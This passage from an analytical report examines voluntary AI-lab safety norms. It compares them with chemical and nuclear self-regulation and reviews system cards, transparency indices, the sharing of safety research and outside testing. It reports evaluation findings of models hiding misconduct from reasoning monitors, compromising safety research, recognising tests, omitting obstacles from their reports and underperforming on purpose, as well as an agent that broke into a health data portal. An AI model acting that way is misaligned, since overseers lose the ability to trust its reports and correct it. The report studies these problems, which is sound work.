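The same two economists, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, reached a much more favorable conclusion about accidents. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (2013) estimates that participation prevented about 3 accidents a year for every 100 plants, a 69 percent reduction. When they instead matched members with similar non-members, the estimate fell to 0.66 accidents per 100 plants, which would still save $180 million a year.

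The difference may arise because an explosion damages the company's own plant and makes the news, while routine emissions mostly harm other people and attract little attention. The code may therefore have helped companies do something they already had good reason to do. A norm among AI labs might likewise work better against failures that embarrass the lab than against risks to outsiders.

Responsible Care also seems to have protected the industry's reputation. Barnett and King (2008), in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, found that an accident at one chemical company harmed the others, and that this harm grew after a major crisis and shrank after the industry set up the program. Along with the findings on pollution, this suggests that a code can reassure people without making its members cleaner. King and Lenox had warned that a trade association can protect its members by managing public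 perceptions instead of fixing the underlying problem.

### What outside certification added

The association later made the program stricter. King wrote in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that the industry responded to the criticism by changing the program's leadership, adding outside verification and designing a system to discipline companies that fell short. King also saw signs that the changes were working. But the article on emissions that King cited came out in 2005, the year certification became mandatory, so it can't have measured the requirement's effect.

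Two later studies measured the effect of third-party certification, and neither found a clear benefit. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) compared members with non-members among 821 plants between 1996 and 2010. On average, certification had no statistically discernible effect on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) found no significant effect on accidents at 1,136 plants over the same years. These results give little support to the hope that outside auditors would fix the program, though they don't prove that certification did nothing.

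The choice of what to audit may explain part of this. Certification under Responsible Care shows that a company has a system for managing safety and pollution, but not that its emissions are below any particular level. Similarly, an outside review confirming that an AI lab followed its own safety framework would not show whether the framework was strict enough.

The program continues. The American Chemistry Council's *Responsible Care Environmental Performance By The Numbers 2025* (2025) reports that nearly 1,200 member plants are under outside audit and that members' hazardous air pollutants have fallen 6 percent since 2017. Without a comparison with non-members, it is unclear how much the program contributed to that fall.

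### How nuclear operators policed each other

The accident at Three Mile Island, a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, partly melted a reactor's core and frightened investors and the public. Barnett and King cite research showing that electric utilities as a group lost market value afterwards. Later that year, the companies that ran America's reactors founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Its founding chairman said that "each licensee is a hostage of each other licensee."

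The political scientist Joseph Rees took the title of his book *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), the main study of INPO, from that remark. Roughly every two years, INPO sends each plant a team that includes experienced staff from other utilities. The team watches operators at work, looks for weaknesses and recommends changes. Because the visiting staff do the same jobs at home, they know where problems tend to go unnoticed, and they take good ideas back with them.

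INPO then grades the plant on a scale from 1, the best, to 5. It keeps the grades from the public but shows them to the industry's chief executives at a private meeting. A chief executive whose plant gets a poor grade is embarrassed in front of the people whose opinion matters most, and has the authority to spend money on improvements. Secrecy probably makes plant staff more willing to talk openly to inspectors, but outsiders can't easily check whether INPO is strict enough.

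The utilities' insurer considers the grades when it sets premiums for covering damage to their plants. It is a mutual insurer, meaning that its policyholders own it, and it requires them to belong to INPO. The utilities share the cost of large claims, so each has a financial interest in the others' safety.

*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) explains that companies may take less care once someone else pays for the damage. Insurance reduces harm only if the insurer more than makes up for this, for example by inspecting customers, charging risky ones more or refusing to cover them. INPO gives the nuclear insurer much of the information it needs to do this.

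The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the federal agency that can shut a plant down, stands behind all this. According to King and Lenox, INPO twice gave the commission its assessment of a plant. The commission followed up with its own inspection and, in one case, ordered a shutdown. Rees called the agency a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". A utility could put up with embarrassment and higher premiums, but it could not run a reactor without the commission's permission. The commission could also learn from INPO about problems its own inspectors might have missed.

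Rees considered INPO highly successful at reducing the risk of accidents. Its share of the credit is hard to measure because every American nuclear utility joined, leaving no outsiders for comparison, and because the government tightened its own rules after 1979. King and Lenox add that INPO had an easier task than the chemical industry's association. INPO dealt with fewer companies, and regulation limited competition among them. A utility that closed a reactor for repairs lost money but rarely had to worry that another utility would take its customers.

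### Does competition make people behave worse?

These industry studies show what companies did, but not whether competition also changes how much their staff care about harming others. Economists have tested this in the laboratory. In the best-known experiment, *Morals and Markets*, Falk and Szech (2013) offered people in Germany a choice between receiving 10 euros and saving a mouse's life. The mice were healthy but no longer needed for research, and would have died without the experiment. If a participant turned down the money, the researchers paid for the mouse to live out its life.

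When people decided alone, 46 percent took the money. Other participants traded in a market, where a buyer and a seller could split 20 euros if they agreed to let the mouse die. In markets with one buyer and one seller, 72 percent of sellers were willing to trade for 10 euros or less. With seven buyers and nine sellers, the figure was 76 percent. Falk and Szech concluded that markets erode moral values. They suggested that traders can share the guilt with a partner, and that seeing others trade makes trading look acceptable. The second explanation fits Bicchieri's account of norms.

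Other economists disputed this reading, noting, for instance, that the traders had several rounds to make a deal while the people deciding alone chose only once. Bartling, Fehr and Özdemir (2023), in *Does Market Interaction Erode Moral Values?*, varied market interaction and repetition separately and attributed the decline to repetition. People who faced the same choice repeatedly became less moral whether or not they were in a market.

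One way to settle such a dispute is to run many different experiments on the same question. For *Competition and moral behavior* (2023), Christoph Huber, Anna Dreber and colleagues invited research teams to design an experiment on whether competition makes people behave less morally. They randomly picked 45 of the 95 designs they received and assigned 18,123 online participants to these experiments.

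Competition made behavior worse on average, but by less than a tenth of a standard deviation. A person drawn at random from the competitive groups would behave worse than one drawn from the other groups about 52 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent if competition had no effect. Results also differed more between experimental designs than chance would explain, which is a reason not to rely on any single experiment, including the one with the mice.

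This makes it less likely that safety norms break down mainly because competition quickly makes people at the labs care less. In the five-lab model, a norm could collapse without anyone's values changing. But the experiments lasted minutes, used small sums, and involved people without colleagues or shareholders. They can't show what years of competition do to a company, or whether the employees who care most about safety eventually leave.

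### What carries over to AI labs

The AI industry resembles nuclear power more than chemicals because only a handful of companies lead it. Their chief executives could all meet in one room, and each would notice if another stayed away. The labs also share a reputation to some extent. Trout, who works for a company that insures AI, argues that an "AI Three Mile Island" would damage the whole industry, which creates a collective action problem because each lab bears only part of the damage from its own mistakes. The chemical industry's experience suggests that a shared reputation is enough to get companies to sign a code but may not make them follow it.

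AI changes faster than the technology that the chemical association and INPO dealt with. A reactor runs for decades, so inspectors can learn what good operation looks like and compare one plant with another. AI labs release new models every few months, and a test that was demanding for one model may be too easy for the next, as METR pointed out about Claude Opus 4.6. An inspector of AI labs would have to keep revising the standard while applying it.

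There is also no settled measure of how safe a lab is. King and Lenox could expose the weakness of Responsible Care only because a law made every large plant report its emissions in the same way. They noted that a study like theirs would be almost impossible in many industries. AI labs mostly choose their own tests and decide how to describe the results. If an AI safety code had as little effect as Responsible Care, outsiders might not be able to tell.

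Labs compete for the same customers, which utilities mostly did not. That makes it riskier for a lab to let a rival's engineers inspect it, since they could learn about unreleased products as well as safety problems. The findings on corporate science suggest that labs would respond by sharing less.

Some of those rivals are also abroad. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission had authority over every plant that INPO inspected, but no regulator can shut down both American and Chinese labs. Nuclear operators faced a similar problem after the 1986 Chernobyl disaster, and in 1989 they founded the World Association of Nuclear Operators to run peer reviews across borders, with no worldwide regulator behind it. But its members had little reason to fear losing business to a foreign reactor. Any proposal to copy INPO for AI would have to deal with the risk that an American lab that slows down can lose customers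 to a Chinese one.

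## Do labs still publish their safety evaluations?

The system card is the closest thing AI has to the standard emissions data that exposed the weakness of Responsible Care, but each lab writes the cards for its own models, largely in its own format. In 2025 Google, OpenAI and xAI each released an important model without one, and the practice seemed to be declining. By late 2026 the leading labs were again publishing cards regularly, and mostly promptly. But outsiders still can't check many of the claims in them, and the cards omit some details that labs used to disclose.

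### From model cards to system cards

In 2019 Margaret Mitchell and colleagues, most of them at Google, proposed that developers publish a "model card" with each machine learning model, a document of one or two pages explaining what the model was for and how well it worked for different groups. One of their examples was a program that detects smiles in photographs, which might work better on some faces than others. *Audit Cards* (2025) lists model cards among several proposals that responded to a lack of reporting standards in AI. Other proposals were for standard documents covering data, systems and AI agents.

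General-purpose models can do far more than a smile detector can, so their developers have more to test. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, it called the accompanying document a system card, and other labs adopted the name. The documents then grew quickly. Anthropic's May 2025 card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 was 120 pages long. The programmer Simon Willison noted that this was nearly three times the length of the card for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Free Systems' *Model Cards*, an online index, lists OpenAI's September 2026 card for GPT-6 Astra at about 28,000 words.

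### What a card contains and what it costs

The system cards from late 2026 cover similar topics. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports tests of whether the model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons, break into computers or automate AI research. It also covers how the model responds to harmful requests, how it behaves when working on its own as an agent, and how it handles prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the model reads. Some of the results are unflattering. For example, as an agent without its usual safeguards, Opus 5.5 refused malicious requests less often than any other model in the comparison.

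OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also has sections on mental health and made-up answers. It devotes nearly 30 pages to monitorability, meaning how well people or other programs can catch misconduct by watching the model's reasoning and actions. Two outside evaluators, the UK's AI Security Institute and Apollo Research, contributed tests.

Google DeepMind summarizes the results of its safety evaluations in a model card and gives them in full in a separate safety report. The *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) covers the model's safeguards, testing for dangerous abilities, and testing by outsiders. It also considers whether the model noticed it was being tested or underperformed on purpose.

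Two examples show how much work can go into a single evaluation result. To compare GPT-6 Astra with an earlier model, OpenAI ran a simulation based on more than 54,000 tasks that its staff had given to its coding agent, Codex. Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos 5.2 reports an exercise in which 32 participants worked on difficult scientific tasks with the model's help, 16 on viruses that infect bacteria and 16 on rare earths. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the card as setting a 16-hour limit. If every participant used the full time, the exercise took more than 500 hours of work before grading.

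Labs would do much of this testing anyway, so in the five-lab model the cost *c* of keeping to the norm includes only the time it takes to write up the results and any damage bad results do to the lab's reputation. A modest gain in standing may be enough to offset it.

### The lapses of 2025

At a summit in Seoul in 2024, Google and other companies promised to disclose what their models could do and how they had assessed the risks. Google released an experimental version of Gemini 2.5 Pro on March 25, 2025. A spokesperson told Fortune (2025) on April 2 that the company had tested the model before release and that a model card was "forthcoming". A week later, Google still hadn't published one. It told TechCrunch that this was because it considered the release experimental, although the public could already use the model.

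Google did not publish its *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) until April 16. The card said that a detailed technical report would follow once the Gemini 2.5 models were generally available, and that Google would report on dangerous abilities separately. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) reports that the delay led British lawmakers to question whether Google had kept its public commitments.

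OpenAI released GPT-4.1 on April 14, when Google had still not published its card. OpenAI told TechCrunch that GPT-4.1 would not get its own card because it was not a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable available.

xAI released Grok 4 on July 9, and Hendrycks's reply to the rebukes that followed didn't explain why it had come without a card. xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) bears the date August 20. Since that is the date of its last update, the gap was six weeks at most.

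| Model | Release | Card | Delay | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | March 25, 2025 | April 16, 2025 | 22 days | Release was experimental |
| GPT-4.1 | April 14, 2025 | None | – | Not a frontier model |
| Grok 4 | July 9, 2025 | By August 20, 2025 | Up to 42 days | None, only that tests had taken place |

Google and OpenAI each argued that its own model didn't need a card, but neither disputed that important models should have one. Labs can weaken a norm by narrowing the cases it covers, even if they never reject it. If "experimental" models are exempt, for example, a lab can delay publishing a card by continuing to call its model experimental.

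xAI's late card is what one would expect if the rebukes worked. But the company may have been planning to publish anyway, and the order of events can't settle which it was. Criticism did not always produce a document, either. Meta never released a technical report for Llama 4, its flagship model that year, as Stanford HAI pointed out.

### Cards in late 2026

Labs that lagged in 2025 now publish cards. The Free Systems index, which runs to September 2026, lists 28 cards from nine labs, including xAI's card for Grok 4.6, three from Meta for its Muse models and one from DeepSeek for V4-Pro. In mid-2025, the Future of Life Institute's *Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compared seven labs and found that DeepSeek had reported no tests of whether its R1 model could help with biological or chemical weapons. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4 had 16 pages on the subject. The index doesn't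 show which models were released without a card, so it is better evidence that the practice has spread than that every lab always follows it.

The clearest evidence that labs publish their safety evaluations on time comes from Anthropic. It launched Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, the same date as its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced their successors on November 9. By November 11, Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer who reviews system cards at length, had published his review of the new system card.

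Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI promised to detail its safety tests in a system card "at launch", and it dated the card September 3. Google's safety report for Gemini 4 Argon is dated only by month, October 2026. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026), which describes the company's approach to the model's safety, came out on October 13. If Google released the model that day, the report came out at most 18 days after the model.

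OpenAI also now publishes system cards for a wider range of releases. In April 2025, it released GPT-4.1 without one. It has since documented an update to two existing models in *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (October 7, 2026) and another model in *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (October 26, 2026). The norm may not explain all of the improvement, since California and the European Union now require some of this reporting by law.

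Labs have made mixed changes to the content of their model cards. Google said that Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) contained more essential information than its earlier cards. Anthropic stopped disclosing certain details about contamination in its card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, by the Norwegian research institute Simula. Contamination occurs when a model sees test questions during training, which inflates its scores. Simula compared the card with four earlier ones from Anthropic and with cards from OpenAI and Google, and found that Anthropic still disclosed more about contamination than the other two companies.

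Some cards are also short because they depend on older ones. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card*, from December 2025, describes the safety measures for GPT-5.2 as largely the same as those in the GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 cards. This avoids repetition, but readers need all three cards to understand GPT-5.2.

### What outsiders can and can't check

Simula found that outsiders could not reproduce several of the strongest test scores in Anthropic's card. Some depended on Anthropic's private testing software, others on a lot of computing power or on settings that customers can't use. Outsiders can't reproduce OpenAI's simulation either, because nobody outside the company has the 54,000 tasks. Anthropic had also added a safeguard that makes the model perform worse on some advanced tasks without telling the user, so an outsider who repeats a test on the public model might get a lower score and not know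 why.

Readers also may not know what result would have changed the lab's decision. In the exercise with scientists, no report made with Mythos 5.2's help scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, but graders estimated that reproducing the work without the model would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. Anthropic concluded that the model had not reached its higher threshold for biological risk. Mowshowitz agreed, but complained that Anthropic had not made clear how high a number would have met that threshold.

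He disagreed with Anthropic's parallel judgment about AI research. METR had just estimated that AI was speeding up research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, possibly as much as 3. Two months earlier, in the Opus 5.5 card, Anthropic had based its assessment partly on the lack of a sustained doubling in the pace of development. So a reader with outside evidence can challenge a lab's conclusion, but only the lab has the internal measurements that might resolve the disagreement.

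Thresholds for rare disasters are hard to set. In its safety report on Gemini 3 Pro, Google DeepMind called its estimates of potential harm highly uncertain because there is little past data to base them on.

Where a result appears in a card can matter as much as whether it appears. In its launch post, Anthropic said Mythos 5 showed low levels of misaligned behavior, such as deception, similar to those of Opus 4.8. The card also reported that the UK's AI Security Institute found Mythos 5 about seven times more likely than older versions to compromise safety research, meaning to work against attempts to test it. Both can be true because the first statement covers many kinds of behavior and the second covers only one. But Simula argued that Anthropic had given such setbacks little prominence under a reassuring headline, and found comparable setbacks in OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.5.

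OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (November 2026) was more direct. Its opening summary disclosed several problems, which Mowshowitz's review, *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), lists. The new models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work. In some tests, GPT-6.2 Astra was also better at hiding misconduct from programs that monitor its reasoning.

The same card reports that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs than its predecessor of recognizing when it was being evaluated. Better disclosure can't fix this problem. If a model behaves well because it suspects a test, its reassuring results would be misleading even if an outsider could reproduce them exactly.

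Longer cards won't necessarily make claims easier to check. *How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims* argues that the priority should be to let readers trace each claim to its evidence. By that standard, a ten-page card that gave its thresholds in advance might be more useful than a hundred pages of scores.

### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

Researchers at Stanford and other universities have measured openness more broadly since 2023. Their index scores developers of foundation models (general-purpose AI models) on 100 indicators, each worth one point. Some cover safety evaluations, while others cover training data, computing power, energy use and how people use the models.

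| Edition | Companies scored | Average | Highest score | Where the information came from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | 37 | 54 | Public documents |
| May 2024 | 14 | 58 | 85 | Reports from all 14 companies |
| December 2025 | 13 | 41 | 95 | Reports from 7 companies, the researchers' own search for 6 |

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) reported an average company score of 40.69. Mistral fell from 55 to 18 and Meta from 60 to 31. OpenAI lost 14 points, Google 6, Anthropic 5 and Amazon 2. IBM and Writer, which sell mainly to businesses, rose significantly, and IBM's 95 is the highest score in the index's history.

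These numbers overstate the decline. In 2025 the researchers changed the indicators for the first time, adding topics and making several existing indicators stricter. They also scored four companies for the first time: DeepSeek (32), Alibaba (26), xAI (14) and Midjourney (14). Without those four, the 2025 average would be about 49, so they account for roughly half of the 17-point fall. The rest reflects the stricter indicators, the loss of five companies that were on the 2024 list, and any real decline. A change in method had also raised the 2024 average by letting companies earn points for new information they revealed in their reports to the researchers.

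Some of the decline was real. In 2024, for example, AI21 Labs disclosed how much computing power and energy it had used for training, but in 2025 it did not.

Participation fell too, and stricter scoring can't directly explain that. In 2024, 74 percent of the companies that the researchers contacted agreed to submit a report, compared with 30 percent (7 of 23) in 2025. The researchers contacted a wider group the second time, including Chinese companies, which probably lowered the percentage. But the number of reports also halved, from 14 to 7. All nine companies scored in both years wrote their own reports in 2024, but Anthropic and Mistral did not in 2025. Companies that prepare a report score considerably higher, so part of Mistral's fall may be due to not preparing one. Anthropic withdrew from this form of disclosure even though it publishes some of the industry's longest system cards.

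Wan and colleagues reached much the same view about evaluations as Simula. They found that companies usually disclosed a wide range of tests but gave too little detail about their methods for others to repeat them. No company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with its tests.

The index also offers some evidence on why companies disclose. Its three most open companies all sell mainly to businesses, which suggests that customers who ask for documentation get it. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, all members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, scored in the middle. Wan and colleagues suggest that these companies want to avoid a low ranking but gain little from a high one. A norm that punished the worst performers but did little to reward the best would have that effect. But the researchers also concluded that scores mostly reflect how much each company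 cares about transparency, rather than industry-wide pressures. That is a problem for any explanation based on competition alone, although IBM is not racing to build the most capable model and so faces less of the pressure that OpenAI does.

### Safety results for agents and in advertising

A model's system card may reveal little about a product built on that model. An AI agent combines a model with tools, memory and permission to act, for example to make purchases on the web. The AI Agent Index, compiled by a team led by Cambridge University, examined 30 leading agents using information available up to the end of 2025. Only four had their own system card: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. The university's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds* reports that the developers of 25 agents disclosed no internal safety results and those of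 23 gave no data from outside testing.

The gap is widest for the agents with the most freedom. Agents that browse the web lacked 64 percent of the safety information the researchers looked for, compared with 43 percent for chat agents. Almost all the agents from outside China run on models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. Leon Staufer, who led the update, said that many developers "tick the AI safety box" by concentrating on the underlying model. They are free riding on the lab's card, a public good that doesn't cover what they need it for. Developers may have run tests they didn't disclose, and one year's figures can't show whether they were ever more open.

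All four exceptions come from labs that already publish system cards for their models, so the norm has spread to these labs' own agents more than to the wider market for agents.

Safety also plays little part in how labs advertise new models. *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders* (Baack, Buschek and Bohacek, 2026) examined launch announcements for 139 models that 11 developers released in 2025. None of the 231 benchmarks, or standard tests, that the developers highlighted dealt with bias, potential harms or safety. Math was the most common subject among the 15 most popular benchmarks.

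The developers' choice of benchmarks also made their products hard to compare. Of the benchmarks they used, 63.2 percent were used by only one developer, and 38.5 percent appeared in only one release. In 36 cases, a developer highlighted a benchmark that it had wholly or partly created. In July 2025, a review found that about 29 percent of the text-only chemistry and biology questions in one popular benchmark had answers that conflicted with published research, yet more than 60 percent of the mentions of that benchmark came after the review.

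Baack and colleagues deliberately excluded system cards, so their study can't show how much safety testing labs reported in them. It does suggest that labs don't expect safety scores to attract buyers. If so, whether labs keep publishing system cards depends more on people who aren't customers, such as researchers, officials and the labs' own staff. Launch posts sometimes discuss safety in other ways, as Anthropic's post for Fable 5 did.

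### How hard critics should be on a poor card

Simula took its most damaging figure, the sevenfold increase, from Anthropic's own card. A lab that withheld such a result, or published no card, would have avoided this criticism. If critics focus on the most detailed cards, disclosure starts to hurt a lab's reputation when it should improve it. In the five-lab model, one lab in that position may be enough to start a collapse. A poor card should therefore not draw more criticism than a missing one.

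Critics can point out the faults in a card without giving quieter labs an advantage. If one lab admits to a mistake in training, a reviewer can object and publicly ask whether its rivals made the same mistake. Reviewers can also credit a lab for disclosing bad news. Mowshowitz praised OpenAI for plainly reporting that its new models had become easier to trick into answering forbidden requests, even though much of the rest of the card alarmed him.

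But if critics accept any system card at all, publishing one could shield a lab from scrutiny, as membership in the chemical industry's Responsible Care program may have shielded polluters. As models become more dangerous, labs will also have stronger reasons to play down risks, because an honest warning could prompt a government to step in. They will also want to keep more of their methods secret from rivals. AI tools can help reviewers get through long cards, but OpenAI alone published four cards, updates or addenda between September 3 and November 17, 2026, and a review that takes a month may appear after the lab has replaced the model.

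## Do labs still share safety research, admit outside testers and report incidents?

A lab can publish a thorough system card and still withhold its best safety methods, choose who tests its models, and not report the harm they do. In 2026 the leading labs were publishing safety research about as often as in earlier years, and they still let outsiders test new models, though largely on the labs' own terms. OpenAI disclosed many cases of misconduct by its agents, but the Australian government learned only in September that one of them had broken into a health data portal in June.

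### Why keep safety research private?

If a lab keeps a safety method private, a rival may release a model that the method would have improved, and researchers elsewhere may spend months rediscovering it. Outsiders also have to guess what the labs are doing. They may neglect an obvious problem because they wrongly assume the labs are working on it, according to *On closed-door AI safety research*, a 2025 essay by a participant in MATS, a training program for AI safety researchers.

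A lab that shares safety research gives up an advantage over its rivals. Business customers pay for reliable models, so a technique that stops a model from cheating on its tasks is also a selling point. A lab might also withhold such work so that it could comply sooner than its rivals if laws tighten. Publishing can also hurt a lab's reputation. If a lab described an effective but expensive safeguard that its own products lacked, it would have to explain why, and a paper about a danger nobody can yet prevent is bad publicity.

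Some reasons for secrecy would remain even if the lab had no rivals, such as the risk of helping attackers. Some researchers also worry that models trained on papers about misbehaving AI will learn to misbehave. The essay suggests that most unpublished safety work stays that way simply because writing a good paper takes time and small engineering improvements hardly seem worth one.

The essay compares AI labs with makers of self-driving cars. In a 2025 study of why those companies rarely share crash data, Sandhaus and colleagues found that people in the industry saw safety knowledge as a private competitive asset. A company can't put its cars on the road until it has shown that they are safe, so this knowledge affects which companies can sell at all. AI labs have mostly not faced such a requirement. If laws or customers start to demand more safety, labs may do more safety research and share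 less of it.

### Tighter rules at Google DeepMind

In April 2025, Melissa Heikkilä and Stephen Morris of the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had made it harder for its researchers to publish. According to the essay's summary of their article, the company held back "strategic" papers on generative AI for six months and required authors to convince several colleagues before publishing. Former researchers said it had become wary of papers that might help competitors or make its Gemini models look less capable or less safe than rivals such as GPT-4.

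Labs could delay papers about building better models without weakening the norm of sharing safety research, but reluctance to publish an unflattering safety comparison would weaken it, because the public has the most to learn from such results.

Current and former OpenAI employees give conflicting accounts of how much safety research the company publishes. Calvin French-Owen, a former employee, wrote in July 2025 that most of its safety work goes unpublished. Leo Gao, a researcher there, said that the company publishes most of its research on extreme risks, but added that a typical colleague might feel more pressure than he does. Steven Adler, another former employee, recalled pushback against publishing such research on several projects. French-Owen and Gao could both be right, since French-Owen also observed that most safety staff worked on practical problems such as abuse and self-harm.

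According to the essay, a prominent Anthropic researcher said in late 2023 that the company's policy was to publish safety research even when this hurt it commercially, though it did not publish everything. These few recollections, several of them anonymous, show that labs withhold some safety work, but not how much.

### What the paper counts show

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) counted the papers nine labs had published on preventing extreme risks, including work on detecting deception in models and supervising systems more capable than their supervisors. It excluded system cards and research aimed mainly at making models more capable.

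| Lab | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | January–May 2026 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 7 | 11 | 20 | 8 | 46 |
| Google DeepMind | 13 | 11 | 9 | 7 | 40 |
| OpenAI | 2 | 12 | 9 | 5 | 28 |
| Meta | 0 | 5 | 1 | 3 | 9 |
| Alibaba | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| DeepSeek, Mistral, xAI, Z.ai | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Google DeepMind's output fell by about a third between 2023 and 2025. This doesn't fit well with the reports of tighter rules, because the fall began a year before them and, at its early 2026 pace, the company would publish about 17 papers that year. The nine labs together published 40 papers in 2024, 41 in 2025 and 24 in the first five months of 2026. So far there is no sign of a decline like the one Arora and colleagues found in corporate science, although that decline took decades.

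The counts could miss much of the research that labs withhold or delay. If a lab starts holding each paper for six months, its count drops only during the first six months and then returns to the usual rate. The labs have also grown quickly, so a steady number of papers may represent a shrinking share of their safety work. The researcher Zach Stein-Perlman kept the list until July 2025 and the institute then extended it, so a small change between 2025 and 2026 may only reflect what each of them chose to include.

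Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI wrote 114 of the 127 papers, while four labs wrote none. This is free riding, but only one lab needs to make and publish a discovery, so the practice of publishing can survive even if many labs contribute nothing. It is more vulnerable to a policy change at one of the three main contributors.

OpenAI also told the institute that it was sharing more unfinished work. In December 2025 the company started a blog on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to act as people intend. One post describes training agents to report their own misbehavior. Blog posts take less work than full papers, but other scientists usually don't review them before publication.

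### Why no lab adopts stricter research norms alone

A published safety result is much more useful to others if somebody has checked it. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) examined ten alignment papers and found that none cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an outside attempt to break its central claim. With so few papers in the sample, the true share of alignment papers that cite such a check could still be as high as 28 percent. The measure may also be too strict, because a paper usually appears before anyone else can replicate it.

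Navaie proposes a code of eight principles for safety research. A lottery would choose which of the more serious claims a third party must try to reproduce, so that a lab could not avoid checks on its strongest claims by presenting them as less serious. Researchers could withhold dangerous details, but a committee would have to keep a public record of what they withheld, why, who could see it, and when to reconsider the decision.

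No lab has much reason to adopt the code alone. It would spend staff time on documentation and on helping critics attack its results, while its rivals used that time to build better models and win funding, staff and customers. This is the bottom row of the five-lab model's table, where no other lab provides and even a willing lab stays out. Starting the code is therefore harder than keeping an existing norm, because several labs would have to adopt it together.

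Navaie suggests three ways to address this. Conferences could reject safety papers that lack the material needed to replicate them. Funders could set aside 5 to 10 percent of their safety budgets for teams that try to refute prominent results. Regulators and public buyers could ask for evidence that meets the code, so following the code would help a lab win contracts.

The conference rule would bind only labs that want to present there, and a lab can publish its results on its own blog instead. The rule might even reduce sharing, since it makes publishing a paper more burdensome. Paying outside teams avoids that problem, but they would often need models or data that only the lab has. Navaie concedes that none of the three removes the disadvantage of going first, and that nobody has tested whether the code makes research more reliable.

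### Who tests the models

Outside testers can find dangers that a lab's own staff missed or chose not to emphasize, but letting testers in exposes an unreleased product and may delay it. In mid-2026, four of the nine labs in the Future of Life Institute's index reported letting outsiders test their newest flagship model before release.

| Lab and model | Outside testers | Longest access | What testers may publish |
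|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-5.5 | UK and US government institutes, Apollo Research, SecureBio, Irregular | Two to three weeks | Findings from before release need OpenAI's approval |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 3.1 Pro | Apollo Research, Dreadnode, Vaultis | Two to three weeks | The company publishes its own summary |
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.7 | UK government institute | Not disclosed | Testers may publish after the company's review |
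| Meta, Muse Spark | Eight organizations, including Apollo Research and Scale AI | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |

Z.ai, a Chinese lab, said it had commissioned no such tests. The institute found no public record of any for the flagship models of xAI, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Mistral.

Two government bodies, the UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested GPT-5.5 for dangerous biological and cyber abilities. OpenAI also showed the British institute prototypes of its safeguards and the reasoning of the programs that monitor for misuse, which made weaknesses easier to find. METR chose not to test the model directly because it was short of staff and already had a longer project with OpenAI on the risks of automated research and loss of control. Labs that want outside testing may therefore have trouble finding enough qualified testers.

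OpenAI and Meta gave some testers a version of the model without the training that makes it refuse harmful requests, and Google DeepMind switched off the filters relevant to each tester's subject. A tester who gets only refusals can't tell what the model would do for someone who got past them. None of the three reported letting testers examine or change the model's internal workings directly.

The Future of Life Institute found a larger gap in outside review of the labs' own tests. None of the nine labs had said that it hired outsiders to check the accuracy and quality of its tests for dangerous abilities. Without that check, readers have to take a lab's results on trust, even when an outside tester adds a second set.

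OpenAI's outside tests of GPT-5.5 ended only after many of its own employees had begun using the model. Meta said its outside tests came first. The order matters more now that labs use powerful agents for their own work, because a model can do damage inside the company before any customer has access to it.

### How long testers get

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had given some staff and outside testers only days to test its newest models, down from months. One person who tested GPT-4 before its release in 2023 had six months, and said that some of the model's dangerous abilities were discovered only after two months. OpenAI replied that it had made its testing more efficient, partly by automating it. The same month, METR wrote that it had tested OpenAI's o3 model over a relatively short time.

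The two to three weeks that OpenAI and Google DeepMind reported in 2026 fall between those extremes. The labs, however, reported the longest access any tester received, while the newspaper described the testers who got the least, so we can't tell from these figures whether testing time has recovered. Automation lets testers do more in a day, but newer models can work for days on a single task, and observing a full run takes that long.

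Competition most directly threatens the time allowed for outside testing. If a rival is about to release a model, a lab loses sales and attention with each additional week of testing. It can shorten the tests without breaking any promise and still list the same respected testers in its system card.

### Who controls the findings

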